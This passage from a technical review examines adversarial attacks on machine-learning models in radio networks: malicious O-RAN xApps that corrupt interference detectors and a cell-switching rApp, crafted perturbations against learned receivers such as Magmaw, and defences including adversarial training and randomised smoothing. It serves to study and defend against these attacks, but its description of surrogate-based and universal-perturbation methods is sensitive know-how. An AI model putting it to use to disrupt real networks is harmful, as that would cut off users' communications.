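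An attacker can change what a learned xApp reads in two ways. A radio transmission can alter the signal before the base station measures it, or a malicious xApp can alter the stored measurements afterwards. The second is a digital attack, even if the rest of the experiment uses real radios, because no channel, clock offset or receiver hardware affects the attacker's change.

### The first interference-classifier tests

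Much of the evidence concerns xApps that detect interference so that the base station can respond. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, used the image classifier ResNet18 to distinguish clean signals from ones with interference, such as a continuous tone or a chirp, whose frequency sweeps across the band. Its input is a scalogram, a picture of a signal's energy over time and frequency. The base station switches to a slower modulation if the classifier classifies the signal as containing a chirp, and changes frequency if it finds a tone.

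The malicious xApp has full knowledge of the classifier and replaces the stored scalograms with perturbed ones. On a public dataset of recorded signals, the classifier was 98.5% accurate before the attack, and both the single-step gradient method and PGD sharply reduced its accuracy. On a second, simulated dataset, accuracy fell from 99.9% to zero under PGD with ε = 0.04. Under the single-step method, it levelled off near random guessing, even with larger perturbations.

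The paper describes a laboratory testbed, but its base station was a MATLAB simulation. The recorded dataset did not give the interference strength, so Sapavath and colleagues used the simulated signals to calculate effects on a network. In the simulation, average capacity fell and more bits were lost, partly because the base station kept responding to nonexistent chirps. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier fails when somebody edits its input, but weaker evidence about what this would do to a cellular network.

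### A testbed with real radios

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, replaced the simulated base station with a small working network. Software-defined radios acted as the base station, a phone, and a jammer that transmitted a continuous tone. The phone sent data at 2.56 GHz in a channel about 5 MHz wide. The base station used a fixed, fast combination of modulation and error correction when the xApp detected no jammer, and adapted the combination to link quality when it detected one.

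Chiejina and colleagues built two versions of the detector. The first takes a greyscale spectrogram of 128 by 128 pixels, which another program makes from the latest 10 ms of I/Q samples (76,800 pairs). The second takes 60 numbers, made up of 15 successive values of each of four performance measurements: the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, the data rate, the share of blocks with errors, and the current modulation and coding.

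A malicious xApp with white-box access changed the stored data. With ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the spectrogram version and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the measurement version. Chiejina and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram version did worse because its input is larger. This agrees with the linear model, in which the advantage of an aligned perturbation grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That advantage is 128 for the spectrogram and about 8 for the measurements. The comparisons do not include random changes of equal size, so they don't show how much of the damage came from alignment.

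An accuracy of 0% also goes beyond the attacker's stated aim of hiding the jammer. If the attack only made jammed signals look clean, the xApp would still label the clean half of the spectrograms correctly, and accuracy would be about 50%. To reach 0%, the attack must also have made clean signals look jammed. The useful measure of how well the attack hides the jammer is the share of jammed inputs that the xApp labels clean.

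To measure the effect on the network, Chiejina and colleagues had the phone send data for 180 seconds, with the jammer on for the second half. Under attack, the xApp failed to report the jammer, so the base station kept its fast settings. The data rate fell and the share of faulty blocks rose. The single-step attack did slightly more harm than PGD, apparently because it altered the newest data sooner. The same jamming was present in the comparison without an attack, so the additional loss came from the xApp's wrong decisions.

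This is a real effect on a working link, but it requires both a jammer and a malicious xApp. The effect also depends on what the xApp controls. Cellular base stations normally adapt their modulation to the link without relying on an xApp, and a network that kept doing so would lose less when the detector failed.

A complete cycle, from collecting the data to sending a decision, took 546 ms in the version that used spectrograms and 56 ms in the version that used performance measurements. Moving I/Q samples to the controller took half of the 546 ms. Both cycles are within the one-second limit, but the shorter one leaves an attacker less time to compute a change.

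### Attacks without the model's weights

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. Their malicious xApp reads the stored spectrograms and the labels that the classifier assigns to them, then trains a surrogate to reproduce those labels. Because the surrogate learns from the classifier's exact inputs and outputs, the xApp has much better information than a remote radio attacker could get.

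Gajjar and colleagues compared several surrogate designs on a similar testbed, with 3,000 spectrograms. The table shows how often each surrogate agreed with the target and the target's accuracy under attack. The universal perturbations were somewhat smaller than the individual ones by the paper's measure of average size, although they use ε = 0.5 and the individual ones use ε = 0.2.

| Surrogate | Agreement with target | Target's accuracy, individual perturbations | Target's accuracy, universal perturbation |
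|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | 98.9% | 5.8% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 66.2% | 37.3% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 50.3% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 72.0% |

A surrogate that reproduces the target's labels well does not necessarily produce perturbations that transfer. ResNet agreed with the target on almost every spectrogram, yet its universal perturbation did less damage than the single-layer network's, even though that network was wrong more than a third of the time. Two models can assign the same labels to ordinary data and still have different boundaries between those labels. An attacker who can't test perturbations on the target would therefore have trouble choosing the best surrogate.

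The universal perturbation mattered mainly because of the time limit. New spectrograms arrived about every half second, but computing a single-step perturbation for one spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet. The attack therefore missed 64.5% of spectrograms with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet. A universal perturbation needs no new gradient for each spectrogram, so the malicious xApp can compute it in advance and add it to each one as it arrives. Faster hardware or a smaller surrogate would shorten the computation. In the white-box experiment, where the attacker used the target's own small network, the single-step attack was fast enough.

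Gajjar and colleagues then ran the MobileNet attacks on the working network. With the universal perturbation, the base station kept its fixed settings, the data rate fell and block errors rose. The individual perturbations had less effect because the xApp got many spectrograms before the attacker could change them. Chiejina and colleagues had restored most of the detector's accuracy with a training method called distillation, but Gajjar and colleagues report that slightly larger perturbations overcame this defense.

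These perturbations were not necessarily subtle. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for image classifiers, ε = 0.5 allows every pixel to change by up to half its range. Chiejina and colleagues noted that changes to their spectrograms were already visible at ε = 0.03. Nobody would normally look at the spectrograms, but an automatic check might detect such a change.

### Switching off cells

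The second target in the black-box study is an rApp that saves electricity by switching off cells when demand is low. Each area has one coverage cell, which stays on, and two capacity cells for busy periods. The rApp chooses which capacity cells to switch on or off based on the share of radio resources in use in the area's cells and their neighbours. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked it with 40 days of data from a real city-wide network, recorded every 15 minutes.

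In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong decision, such as switching off both capacity cells when they are busy. With MobileNet as the surrogate and ε = 0.5, a universal perturbation produced the chosen decision in 68.8% of cases and any wrong decision in 90.0%. A perturbation computed on the target's own design raised these rates to 78.6% and 95.3%. DenseNet, the best surrogate for the interference detector, produced the chosen decision in only 32.4% of cases.

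PGD with DenseNet took almost 30 minutes to attack 500 examples, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, an attacker could prepare individual perturbations for about 250 examples in the 15 minutes between measurements. This is enough for a small network, but a universal perturbation would suit a larger one better.

The effect on the network was measured in a commercial emulator, which imitates base stations and phones in software. The emulated network had three coverage cells and six capacity cells. When the attack switched off two capacity cells during busy hours, their users moved to a coverage cell and total throughput dropped sharply. The rApp is an easier target for a malicious program than the interference detector because its measurements change slowly and it has no one-second deadline.

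### What write access already allows

All three Open RAN studies assume that the attacker has a program (an xApp) inside the controller with permission to change another xApp's data. Open RAN's security rules are supposed to make this difficult. An xApp has to identify itself with a certificate signed by the operator, and the controller should restrict what each xApp can read and write. Gajjar and colleagues argue that a malicious xApp could still get in through a compromised supplier, or get excessive permissions through a configuration error. They add that most controllers do not monitor an xApp's behavior after admitting it. These routes are plausible, but the experiments gave the malicious xApp its access and did not test whether it could get past an operator's checks.

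An attacker with this access may not need gradients. To hide a jammer, it could replace the newest spectrogram with an old, clean one, which the detector would almost certainly label as clean. In the 2023 testbed, the xApp also wrote its output to the shared database, where the simulated base station read it. If the attacker could write to that entry, it could have changed the output directly. Computed perturbations are useful mainly when something else in the network checks the data or when the attacker can change only part of it. An experiment with such checks would show whether adversarial machine learning adds much to an ordinary breach of access control.

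### What an outside transmitter could do

Gajjar and colleagues discuss attackers outside the controller but do not test one. They suggest that a company with access to a network's published analytics could train a surrogate model on them and then design a radio signal to mislead an xApp. They cite RAFA as a precedent, although its over-the-air test was a white-box attack on a channel predictor, and its black-box test was simulated. They also describe an experiment in which a jammer used network analytics to time its transmissions, which saved energy but did not require a crafted signal.

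A radio attack on the spectrogram detector would have to produce the right changes in the picture. The brightness of each point depends on the power at one moment and frequency. If S is the phone's signal there and P is the attacker's, the received power is

|S + P|² = |S|² + |P|² + 2|S||P| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two. The phone is sending data that the attacker doesn't know in advance, so φ is unpredictable and the last term can brighten or darken the point. If P has a tenth of the amplitude of S, the power ends up between 0.81 and 1.21 times its original value, and the attacker can't choose where in that range. In parts of the picture with no signal, the attacker can add power but can't remove the noise that is already there.

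A malicious xApp can darken any pixel in the spectrogram, and the perturbations in these studies do so. A transmitter can only add power, so it could not send them unchanged. The attacker would have to compute a perturbation within that limit and average over the unknown angles, much as RAFA averages over phases and delays. The attacker also doesn't know which 10 ms the controller will use. With one spectrogram every 546 ms, the attacker would have to transmit about 50 times as much signal as the detector examines, and the base station would receive all of it as interference.

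A transmitter has even less control over the performance measurements. It can lower the signal-to-interference ratio, but this also tends to raise the error rate and reduce the data rate, so it can't set the four measurements separately. To hide a jammer, it would have to make the link look better than it is while interfering with it. Likewise, someone with many phones could make a cell look busier to the power-saving rApp, but making a busy cell look empty would require stopping other people's traffic.

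A jammer may be able to escape the spectrogram detector more easily by sending interference that resembles ordinary cellular traffic. In both testbeds with real radios, the detector was trained on only one kind of interference, a continuous tone, which appears as a bright line across the spectrogram. It might classify traffic-like interference as clean because its training data included no examples of it. This attack might require no knowledge of the model.

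These studies therefore leave open whether a crafted radio signal can mislead an xApp. Their testbeds already have most of what is needed to test this. Experimenters could leave the database unaltered, have the jamming radio transmit a perturbation along with its tone, and compare the xApp's outputs with those it gives when noise of the same power replaces the perturbation.

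## Attacks on learned transmitters and receivers

When a crafted signal misleads a modulation classifier or an xApp, the phones on the channel may still get their data. But when a neural network decodes the data, its mistakes are errors in the message.

In a conventional link, the transmitter adds redundant bits for error correction, then modulates the signal. The receiver uses known symbols, called *pilots*, to estimate and undo the channel's effect, then recovers the bits and corrects the remaining errors. A neural network can replace one or more of these stages. An autoencoder replaces both the transmitter and the receiver. In *joint source-channel coding* (JSCC), it also compresses the data, turning a photograph, for example, directly into radio symbols.

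An attacker who targets such a link wants to break communication, just as a jammer does, so whether the message survives no longer distinguishes a crafted signal from jamming. The remaining difference is that a crafted signal should do more damage than Gaussian noise of equal power. The usual measure of damage is the *block error rate*, the share of blocks that the receiver decodes wrongly.

### The first attack on an autoencoder

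Sadeghi and Larsson made this comparison in simulation in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (2019). Their autoencoder sends 4 bits at a time. The encoder turns each of the 16 possible messages into seven I/Q pairs, and the decoder has to identify the message from the 14 numbers that arrive. Only noise and the attacker's perturbation change the signal on the way.

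The attacker doesn't know which message will be sent, so Sadeghi and Larsson adapted Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm for universal perturbations, using random messages and noise in place of images. A perturbation computed from only ten random messages raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude, even at low perturbation-to-signal ratios, and did more damage than noise of equal power.

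Sadeghi and Larsson then tested an attacker who did not know the model and was not synchronised with the transmitter. They computed perturbations on a fully connected autoencoder, kept those that still worked after a random time shift, and combined them into one. The combined perturbation still did more damage than noise to a convolutional autoencoder. Transferring an attack between autoencoders is harder than between modulation classifiers, because each autoencoder learns its own 16 waveforms.

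Sadeghi and Larsson also attacked a conventional link that uses BPSK and a Hamming code, which adds three check bits to every four data bits. Without an attack, this link performs about as well as the autoencoder. At a PSR of −6 dB, the crafted perturbation harmed the conventional link roughly as much as noise did, and the conventional link withstood noise better than the convolutional autoencoder. They concluded that the conventional design was more robust to both crafted perturbations and noise.

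The noise result supports this, but the experiment used a perturbation designed for autoencoders, so it may have missed a weakness in the conventional link. An attacker could design a perturbation for the Hamming code instead. Some pairs of Hamming codewords differ in only three bits, and with an average signal power of 1, the boundary between them is √3 = 1.73 units from each. A perturbation at −6 dB has a length of 1.33, so an attacker who concentrates it on those three bits covers 77% of that distance for the one message in eight whose bits have the vulnerable signs. Noise of equal power typically covers 20%.

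### A generator of many perturbations

A receiver can learn to remove a perturbation that never changes. It subtracts the known pilots from the received signal and averages the remainder over many transmissions, which cancels the noise and leaves the perturbation. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) did this with 10,000 pilot signals in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* and completely removed the effect of a single universal perturbation.

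Their own attack trains a generator, a neural network G that turns a random number z into a new perturbation each time. Training looks for the generator that solves

maximise E[L(f(y + e^(jθ)G(z)), f(y))] subject to ‖G(z)‖² ≤ p,

where y is the received signal, f is the target network, θ is a random phase and p is the power limit. Two further terms shape the output. One rewards differences between successive perturbations, so that their average reveals little. The other rewards perturbations that a discriminator can't distinguish from Gaussian noise.

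Bahramali and colleagues simulated attacks on three targets: the 4-bit autoencoder, a modulation classifier, and an OFDM receiver in which one network estimates the channel and recovers the data. Without defences, the generator was clearly better than a single perturbation only against the autoencoder. The defences made a larger difference:

| Target | Defence | Single perturbation | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
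| Autoencoder, PSR −6 dB | Adversarial training | Ineffective | Block error rate rises by four orders of magnitude |
| OFDM receiver, PSR −10 dB | Adversarial training | Negligible effect | Bit error rate rises ninefold |
| Modulation classifier | Subtraction | Accuracy falls from 69% to 67% | Accuracy falls from 69% to 23% |

The last result is partly due to the failure of the defence. The defender knew the generator's design but not its weights, so it trained its own copy and subtracted that copy's output from the signal. The output didn't match the actual perturbation, so subtracting it in effect added a second one. Bahramali and colleagues report that this made their attack stronger. The attack stopped working when they gave the defender the exact generator, but they consider it unrealistic for a defender to know that much.

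Using a surrogate model trained on similar data weakened the attack only slightly. However, the attack was compared with a single universal perturbation, not with noise of equal power, so it is unclear how much of the ninefold increase for the OFDM receiver a plain jammer would have caused.

The resemblance to noise is also limited. When the discriminator had no influence on the perturbations, a detector distinguished them from Gaussian noise with an F1 score of 0.99, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing. A moderate weight on resemblance lowered the score to 0.61 while barely weakening the attack, and a large weight lowered it to 0.53 but made the attack much weaker. The detector judged only the statistical pattern. At an SNR of 14 dB, a perturbation with a PSR of −6 dB has 6.3 times the power of the noise. A receiver with a record of its usual noise level would measure more than seven times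 that level, even if the perturbation had the same statistical pattern as noise.

The simulation rotates each perturbation by one random phase but does not model delay or a separate channel from the attacker to the receiver. RAFA was later built to handle both.

### Learned 5G receivers with error correction

A practical link is far larger than the 4-bit autoencoder and has strong error correction. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) simulates two learned 5G receivers, DeepRx and the Sionna NeuralReceiver. In each, a neural network processes the received signal and passes its results to a conventional decoder for LDPC codes, which 5G uses to protect data. The signal uses QPSK and spans 14 OFDM symbols, 128 subcarriers and two receiving antennas, so the attacker can perturb 3,584 complex numbers.

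The standard attacks, a 100-step PGD attack and a single gradient step, raised the block error rate hardly more than a Gaussian jammer of equal power would have. Saini and colleagues traced this apparent robustness to the way the decoder treats confident guesses.

For each coded bit, the network outputs a number ℓ whose sign gives the predicted bit value and whose size gives the confidence of that prediction. The decoder combines these numbers in ten rounds of parity checks, using the function tanh(ℓ/2). This function is almost flat for confident predictions, so raising ℓ from 10 to 11 changes it by less than 0.0001. In the Sionna receiver, the gradient shrank from about 10⁻³ after the first round to 10⁻⁷ after the fifth, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow.

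Saini and colleagues therefore aimed at the decoder's input. They maximised the average over all coded bits of

max(0, m − sⱼℓⱼ),

where sⱼ is +1 or −1 according to the true value of bit j, and m is 2. The expression grows as the network becomes less sure of the bit or guesses it wrongly, and its gradient doesn't pass through the decoder. On channels that the attacker had not seen, the resulting perturbations ruined half the Sionna receiver's blocks at a PSR of −10 dB. Noise needed −1.5 dB, or seven times the power. The SNR was about 5 dB, so the perturbation had only a third of the power of the ordinary noise.

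Some of this advantage may come from timing. The perturbations concentrated on the OFDM symbols that carry pilots, while the jammer spread its noise over all 14 symbols. Two of the 14 probably carry the pilots, because the 2,784 coded bits fill 1,392 QPSK symbols, which is exactly 12 OFDM symbols with 116 subcarriers in use. A jammer that put all its noise into the two pilot symbols would be seven times as strong there, which matches the measured advantage. Noise aimed at the pilots would therefore be a better baseline, and it would also be worth trying on a conventional receiver, which needs the pilots too.

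The simulation adds the perturbation directly at the antennas, with perfect synchronisation. Saini and colleagues describe the result as a vulnerability of the receiver model rather than an attack that could be carried out over the air.

### Magmaw

In *Magmaw* (2023, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025), Chang, Sun and colleagues attacked four learned JSCC systems, for images, video, speech and text, running between real radios. JSCC quality declines gradually as noise increases, whereas a conventional digital link delivers a perfect file until noise overwhelms the error correction, then fails abruptly. Each system rounds its encoder's output to the nearest QPSK, 16-QAM or 64-QAM points and transmits them over OFDM.

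The attacker doesn't know the model's weights, the modulation, the compression rate, the order in which the transmitter assigns symbols to subcarriers, or whether the current signal carries a picture or a sentence. It knows the carrier frequency, the general type of model and the possible rates. Unlike RAFA, the attack needs only the statistics of the attacker's own channel to the receiver. To get them, Chang's team moved the attacker's antenna around and recorded 2,000 channel measurements.

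A single generator produces the perturbations for all four kinds of content. In each training step, the program picks a kind of content, a modulation, a rate and a pair of channels. It then puts the generator's output through the changes it might undergo in a real attack:

1. It repeats the perturbation to cover the longest possible signal.
2. It shuffles the values across the subcarriers.
3. It applies a random delay and phase.
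4. It scales the result to the power limit.

The program then adjusts the generator to increase the receiver's error. A discriminator pushes the attacked signals to resemble clean ones, and another loss term keeps the perturbations varied, as in Bahramali and colleagues' method.

The surrogate models closely resembled the targets. For the image system, they had 6 or 10 layers instead of 8, and some layers had 56 or 72 filters instead of 64. They were also trained on different data. The main results therefore apply to an attacker who knows the published design but not the trained weights.

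### Magmaw's measured effects

The link ran between two software-defined radios at 2.4 GHz in a 10 m by 8 m room. A third radio with one antenna sent the perturbations from behind a wall, at perturbation-to-signal ratios of −20 to −10 dB.

| Content | Measure of quality | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Falls by up to 8.04 dB |
| Video | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Falls by up to 8.29 dB |
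| Speech | Mean squared error | Up to 3.91 times the error under baseline attacks |
| Text | BLEU, the overlap with the original wording (1 is perfect) | Falls to as little as 0.338 |

A drop of 8.04 dB means the squared error in the picture grew by a factor of 6.4. Video quality fell slightly more because the decoder builds each frame on earlier ones, which carries errors forward.

Gaussian noise at the same PSR did much less damage than Magmaw. An ordinary universal perturbation lowered image quality by up to 5.68 dB less than Magmaw did, and the gap was up to 4.85 dB for one that allowed for random delays and phases. Perturbations from Bahramali and colleagues' method, trained on an autoencoder for short messages, did about as little damage as noise. Their weak effect is probably due more to the training target than to the generator, since perturbations trained on one kind of content also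 transferred poorly to other kinds.

The 64-QAM links were slightly more robust than the QPSK ones, whereas dense modulations had degraded most when senders perturbed their own conventional signals. In a JSCC link, a shift to a neighbouring point causes a small numerical error rather than wrong bits, and a denser grid rounds the encoder's output more finely.

The attack also misled programs that used the received data. Three video classifiers and one model that recognises events from pictures and sound gave wrong answers in 81.6% of cases on average, only 8.7% less than under white-box attacks. Chang and colleagues did not send the same content over a conventional link, so the loss can't be compared with the benefit of using JSCC. With a perturbation 10 dB below the signal, QPSK with good error correction would normally deliver an intact file, although it might need more bandwidth.

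### Magmaw against defences

Chang and colleagues tested defenders with different amounts of knowledge. The first three defenders in the table know the generator's design and how the attacker trains it, but not its weights.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower quality without an attack, and little protection during one |
| Subtracting a perturbation from the defender's own generator | Lower quality than with no defence |
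| Detection by a neural network | AUC of 54–57% after further training in use |
| Subtraction with complete knowledge of the attack | Attack neutralised |
| Subtraction with complete knowledge except the time and frequency offsets | Attack weakened by at most 21.42% |

AUC is the chance that a detector gives an attacked signal a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. When Magmaw's training left out the discriminator and the variety term, the detector caught about 75% of perturbed signals. The near-random result therefore depends on the attacker having trained against a detector.

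Receivers can make a simpler check, missing so far, by measuring how far the arriving points lie from the expected ones. On an otherwise clean link, a PSR of −10 dB would increase that distance noticeably. The measurement couldn't distinguish an attack from ordinary interference, but it could prompt the radio to change frequency or switch to a conventional mode.

### Encrypted images and channel measurements

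Encrypting the images kept them confidential but didn't stop Magmaw from lowering their quality by up to 5.88 dB without the secret key. JSCC produces continuous values instead of bits, so Chang and colleagues used an encryption method based on a problem called *learning with errors*, in which decryption tolerates small errors. An error that the attacker adds to the encrypted signal passes through decryption into the picture. Conventional secure links add a code that reveals any changed bit, but a JSCC receiver can't apply such a strict check to its symbols because ordinary noise changes them every time.

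In a second case study, Chang and colleagues tested Magmaw on DLoc and FIRE, the two models that RAFA had attacked. They first hardened both models with the adversarial training that RAFA's developers proposed. At a PSR of −12 dB, Magmaw lowered the SNR of FIRE's predictions by 3.8 dB more than RAFA did. DLoc's 90th-percentile position error rose from 0.71 m to 2.7 m. The adversarial training may have weakened RAFA more than Magmaw, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger against unprotected models.

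### Attacks described as undetectable

More recent work on autoencoders has mostly changed how the attacker searches for a perturbation. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) uses a generative adversarial network. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) bases its white-box attack on a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the best candidates.

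*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes an attack by several transmitters at once. Four attackers, each with 16 antennas, aim beams at four receivers. Some of each beam leaks to the other receivers, and the combined leakage could reveal the attack. One neural network therefore sets the attackers' transmit powers based on the receivers' positions. A second generates each perturbation from the current attack channel and beam direction.

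The test was a simulation in which the transmitter, receivers and attackers were synchronised. The channel changed independently with every symbol, and the generator was given the channel information it needed to adapt. Jiang and colleagues call this an information-rich attacker and present it as a worst case. Their method had the highest success rate of the six crafted attacks they compared, but they did not compare it with Gaussian noise. Their success rate also counts every wrongly decoded message, including any that would have failed from noise and fading alone.

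They judged undetectability by the distance between the attacked signal and the same signal without the attack. A real receiver can't make this comparison because it never has the clean signal. It could miss a large change that resembles fading, or notice a small one that recurs during the pilots. The detector tests on Magmaw were closer to a receiver's task, since the detector had to classify signals without seeing their clean versions.

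## Defences and what they cost

A defender can train the model differently, filter or check its input, or switch to another source of information when the input looks wrong. These defences may reduce accuracy on ordinary signals, lengthen training or slow decisions.

The measured benefit of a defence depends heavily on how the experimenter computes the attack. Perturbations designed for the original model may fail on the defended one only because its boundaries between labels have moved. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and computes a new perturbation against the whole system, including any filter or detector. A defence that fails against an adaptive attack protects a radio only until the attacker learns about it.

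### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attacker's search part of the model's training. For each batch of examples, the program looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, adds it, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the result. It looks for weights θ that solve

minimise E[max L(f(x + δ; θ), y)],

where the maximum is over all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The defender has to choose ε in advance and assumes that real attacks will resemble the ones used in training. The program also has to recompute the perturbations as the weights change. With K gradient steps per perturbation, each update takes about K + 1 passes through the network instead of one.

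Liu and colleagues trained FIRE, the channel predictor, on perturbations found by RAFA's search. For each batch they computed five perturbations at a budget of 10% and trained on the whole batch with each one. Under an attack with a budget of 30%, the SNR of the original model's predictions fell from 17.79 dB to 10.16 dB, while the retrained model's was 14.09 dB. Training took about 125 minutes instead of 5, but it is done only once and adds no delay in use.

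The paper describes this as a 57% improvement in robustness, but its figures show the loss shrinking from 7.63 dB to 3.70 dB, or by about 52%. That is a useful gain, especially since perturbations at a 30% budget had nearly six times the power of those at 10%. But 14.09 dB is still below the 15 to 20 dB that FIRE has to reach. Liu and colleagues don't report the retrained model's SNR without an attack, so any loss of accuracy from retraining is unknown. Training against RAFA also only partly protected against a different attack, Magmaw.

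In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) measured how defending modulation-recognition networks affects their accuracy. They trained two networks on perturbed signals from RadioML 2018.01A, using seven gradient steps to compute each perturbation. They then attacked each defended network using 20 steps and full knowledge of its weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all noise levels.

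| Network and training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 45.2 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional, trained at −20 dB | 37.2 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| Convolutional, trained at −15 dB | 32.4 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 21.4 |
| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| ResNet, trained at −20 dB | 36.1 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| ResNet, trained at −15 dB | 31.2 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 28.1 |

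A defence tuned to one perturbation size can fail at another. After training at −20 dB, the convolutional network classified 25.1% of signals correctly under an attack of that size, but only 13.7% when the perturbation had about three times the power. Training at −15 dB raised the second figure to 21.4% but lowered accuracy on clean signals by another five percentage points. For the ResNet, training at −15 dB instead of −20 dB brought no benefit, even against the stronger attack.

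The ResNet's defence lowers overall accuracy if attacks are rare. If a share q of signals carries a perturbation at −20 dB, the ordinary network is right on 60.8(1 − q) + 17.7q percent of signals and the defended one on 36.1(1 − q) + 32.5q percent. The defended network does better only if q exceeds 63%. For the convolutional network, the threshold is 29%. A user harmed far more by errors caused by an attacker than by ordinary ones might still use the defence at lower attack rates.

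Some errors may be impossible for any defence to prevent. In a test on RadioML 2016.10A, the adversarially trained network could no longer distinguish 16-QAM from 64-QAM. Maroto and colleagues suspect that a perturbation at −20 dB is large enough to turn one of these modulations into the other. If so, the label counted as an error is correct for the received signal.

Maroto and colleagues also examined what the networks had learned, by computing perturbations that made signals look more like BPSK. Against the adversarially trained network, these perturbations moved the received points further towards BPSK's two true positions. This suggests that the network relied more on the features that define a modulation. The researchers expect such features to survive a change of channel better, but left testing this to future work.

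### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and chooses the label the model gives most often. A small perturbation hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. Unlike adversarial training, smoothing guarantees that no perturbation shorter than a certain radius can change the answer, whatever its shape.

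In the standard version the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If 97.7% of the copies agree, the radius is 2σ. If 99.99% agree, it is 3.7σ.

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* compares smoothing with adversarial training on the same five model designs. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained both defences for a PSR of −20 dB and attacked them digitally at −10 dB, which is ten times the power. The table gives percentages averaged over the five designs. The first row is an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, and the other rows are accuracies.

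| Defence and test | Activity, NTU-Fi | Activity, CSI-Bench | Identity, NTU-Fi | Identity, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack (F1) | 97.0 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 95.2 | 84.4 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training, attacked | 36.3 | 9.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| Smoothing, no attack | 93.7 | 77.8 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| Smoothing, attacked | 28.6 | 22.5 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
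| Smoothing, certified | 82.1 | 39.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 |

Both defences kept most of the models' accuracy on unattacked signals, but neither reliably protected activity recognition. Accuracy on NTU-Fi under attack varied by about 40 percentage points between model designs. The study doesn't report how undefended models perform under the same attack, which used more steps than its other tests, so the exact gain from the defences is unclear.

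The identity results look better than they are, because undefended models already resisted most of these targeted attacks. Some models also scored higher under attack than without one, which could not happen if both scores counted the same errors. The score under attack probably counts as errors only the cases where the attacker got the chosen wrong answer, or leaves out examples the model had already misclassified.

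The certified figures apply to far weaker perturbations than those used in the attack. An NTU-Fi activity example has 85,500 amplitudes, so the smoothing noise has a length of √85,500 σ, or 292σ. Even if 99.99% of the noisy copies agree, the guaranteed radius is 1/79 of that length, which corresponds to 38 dB less power. If the noise is itself 20 dB below the signal, the guarantee ends at a PSR of about −58 dB, less than two millionths of the signal's power. This is an estimate, because the study gives the radius (0.59) in the units of the model's input, not as a power ratio. The difference in perturbation strength would explain how 82.1% of examples can have a certified answer when an attack at −10 dB leaves only 28.6% correct.

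Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing offers the strongest overall security. Smoothing's guarantee is too weak to support that conclusion for the radio attacks described so far, and under attack each method did better on one of the two activity datasets.

Voting also multiplies the delay. On a small device, the estimated time per decision is 446 ms for LeNet, a compact convolutional network, and 1.1 ms for a simple fully connected network. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a study of fake-speech detectors, uses 100 noisy copies for smoothing. Processing that many in sequence would take LeNet 45 seconds and the simple network 0.11 seconds. But the simple network needs more than three times the memory (43 MiB against 12 MiB). Storing its weights as 8-bit numbers would cut this by three quarters, but could make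 the network less accurate and less robust.

### Consistency training and distillation

*SecureSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) trains a Wi-Fi sensing model to give similar probabilities for three versions of each example: the original, a copy with random noise, and a copy with a single-step gradient perturbation. The loss is the usual classification error plus a penalty for differences between the three predictions. Training takes about three times as long, but the finished model is no slower.

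With the defence, accuracy in recognising six activities without an attack rose slightly, from 96.6% to 98.1%. Under the largest single-step perturbation (ε = 0.3), the defended model was 80.3% accurate, compared with 4.5% for the undefended model and 61.7% for the best version of ordinary adversarial training. In identity recognition, the defence raised accuracy under the same attack from 4.6% to 62.6%. Yang and colleagues also varied the perturbation sizes at random in training and testing, and the activity model still averaged 94.0% accuracy.

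These attacks were probably too weak to find the worst case. At ε = 0.05, the activity model was more accurate under attack (98.9%) than with no perturbation. An ideal attack would never raise accuracy, because the attacker could always add nothing instead, so these attacks must have missed stronger perturbations. All the gradient attacks took one step, and a multi-step attack on the defended model would be a harder test.

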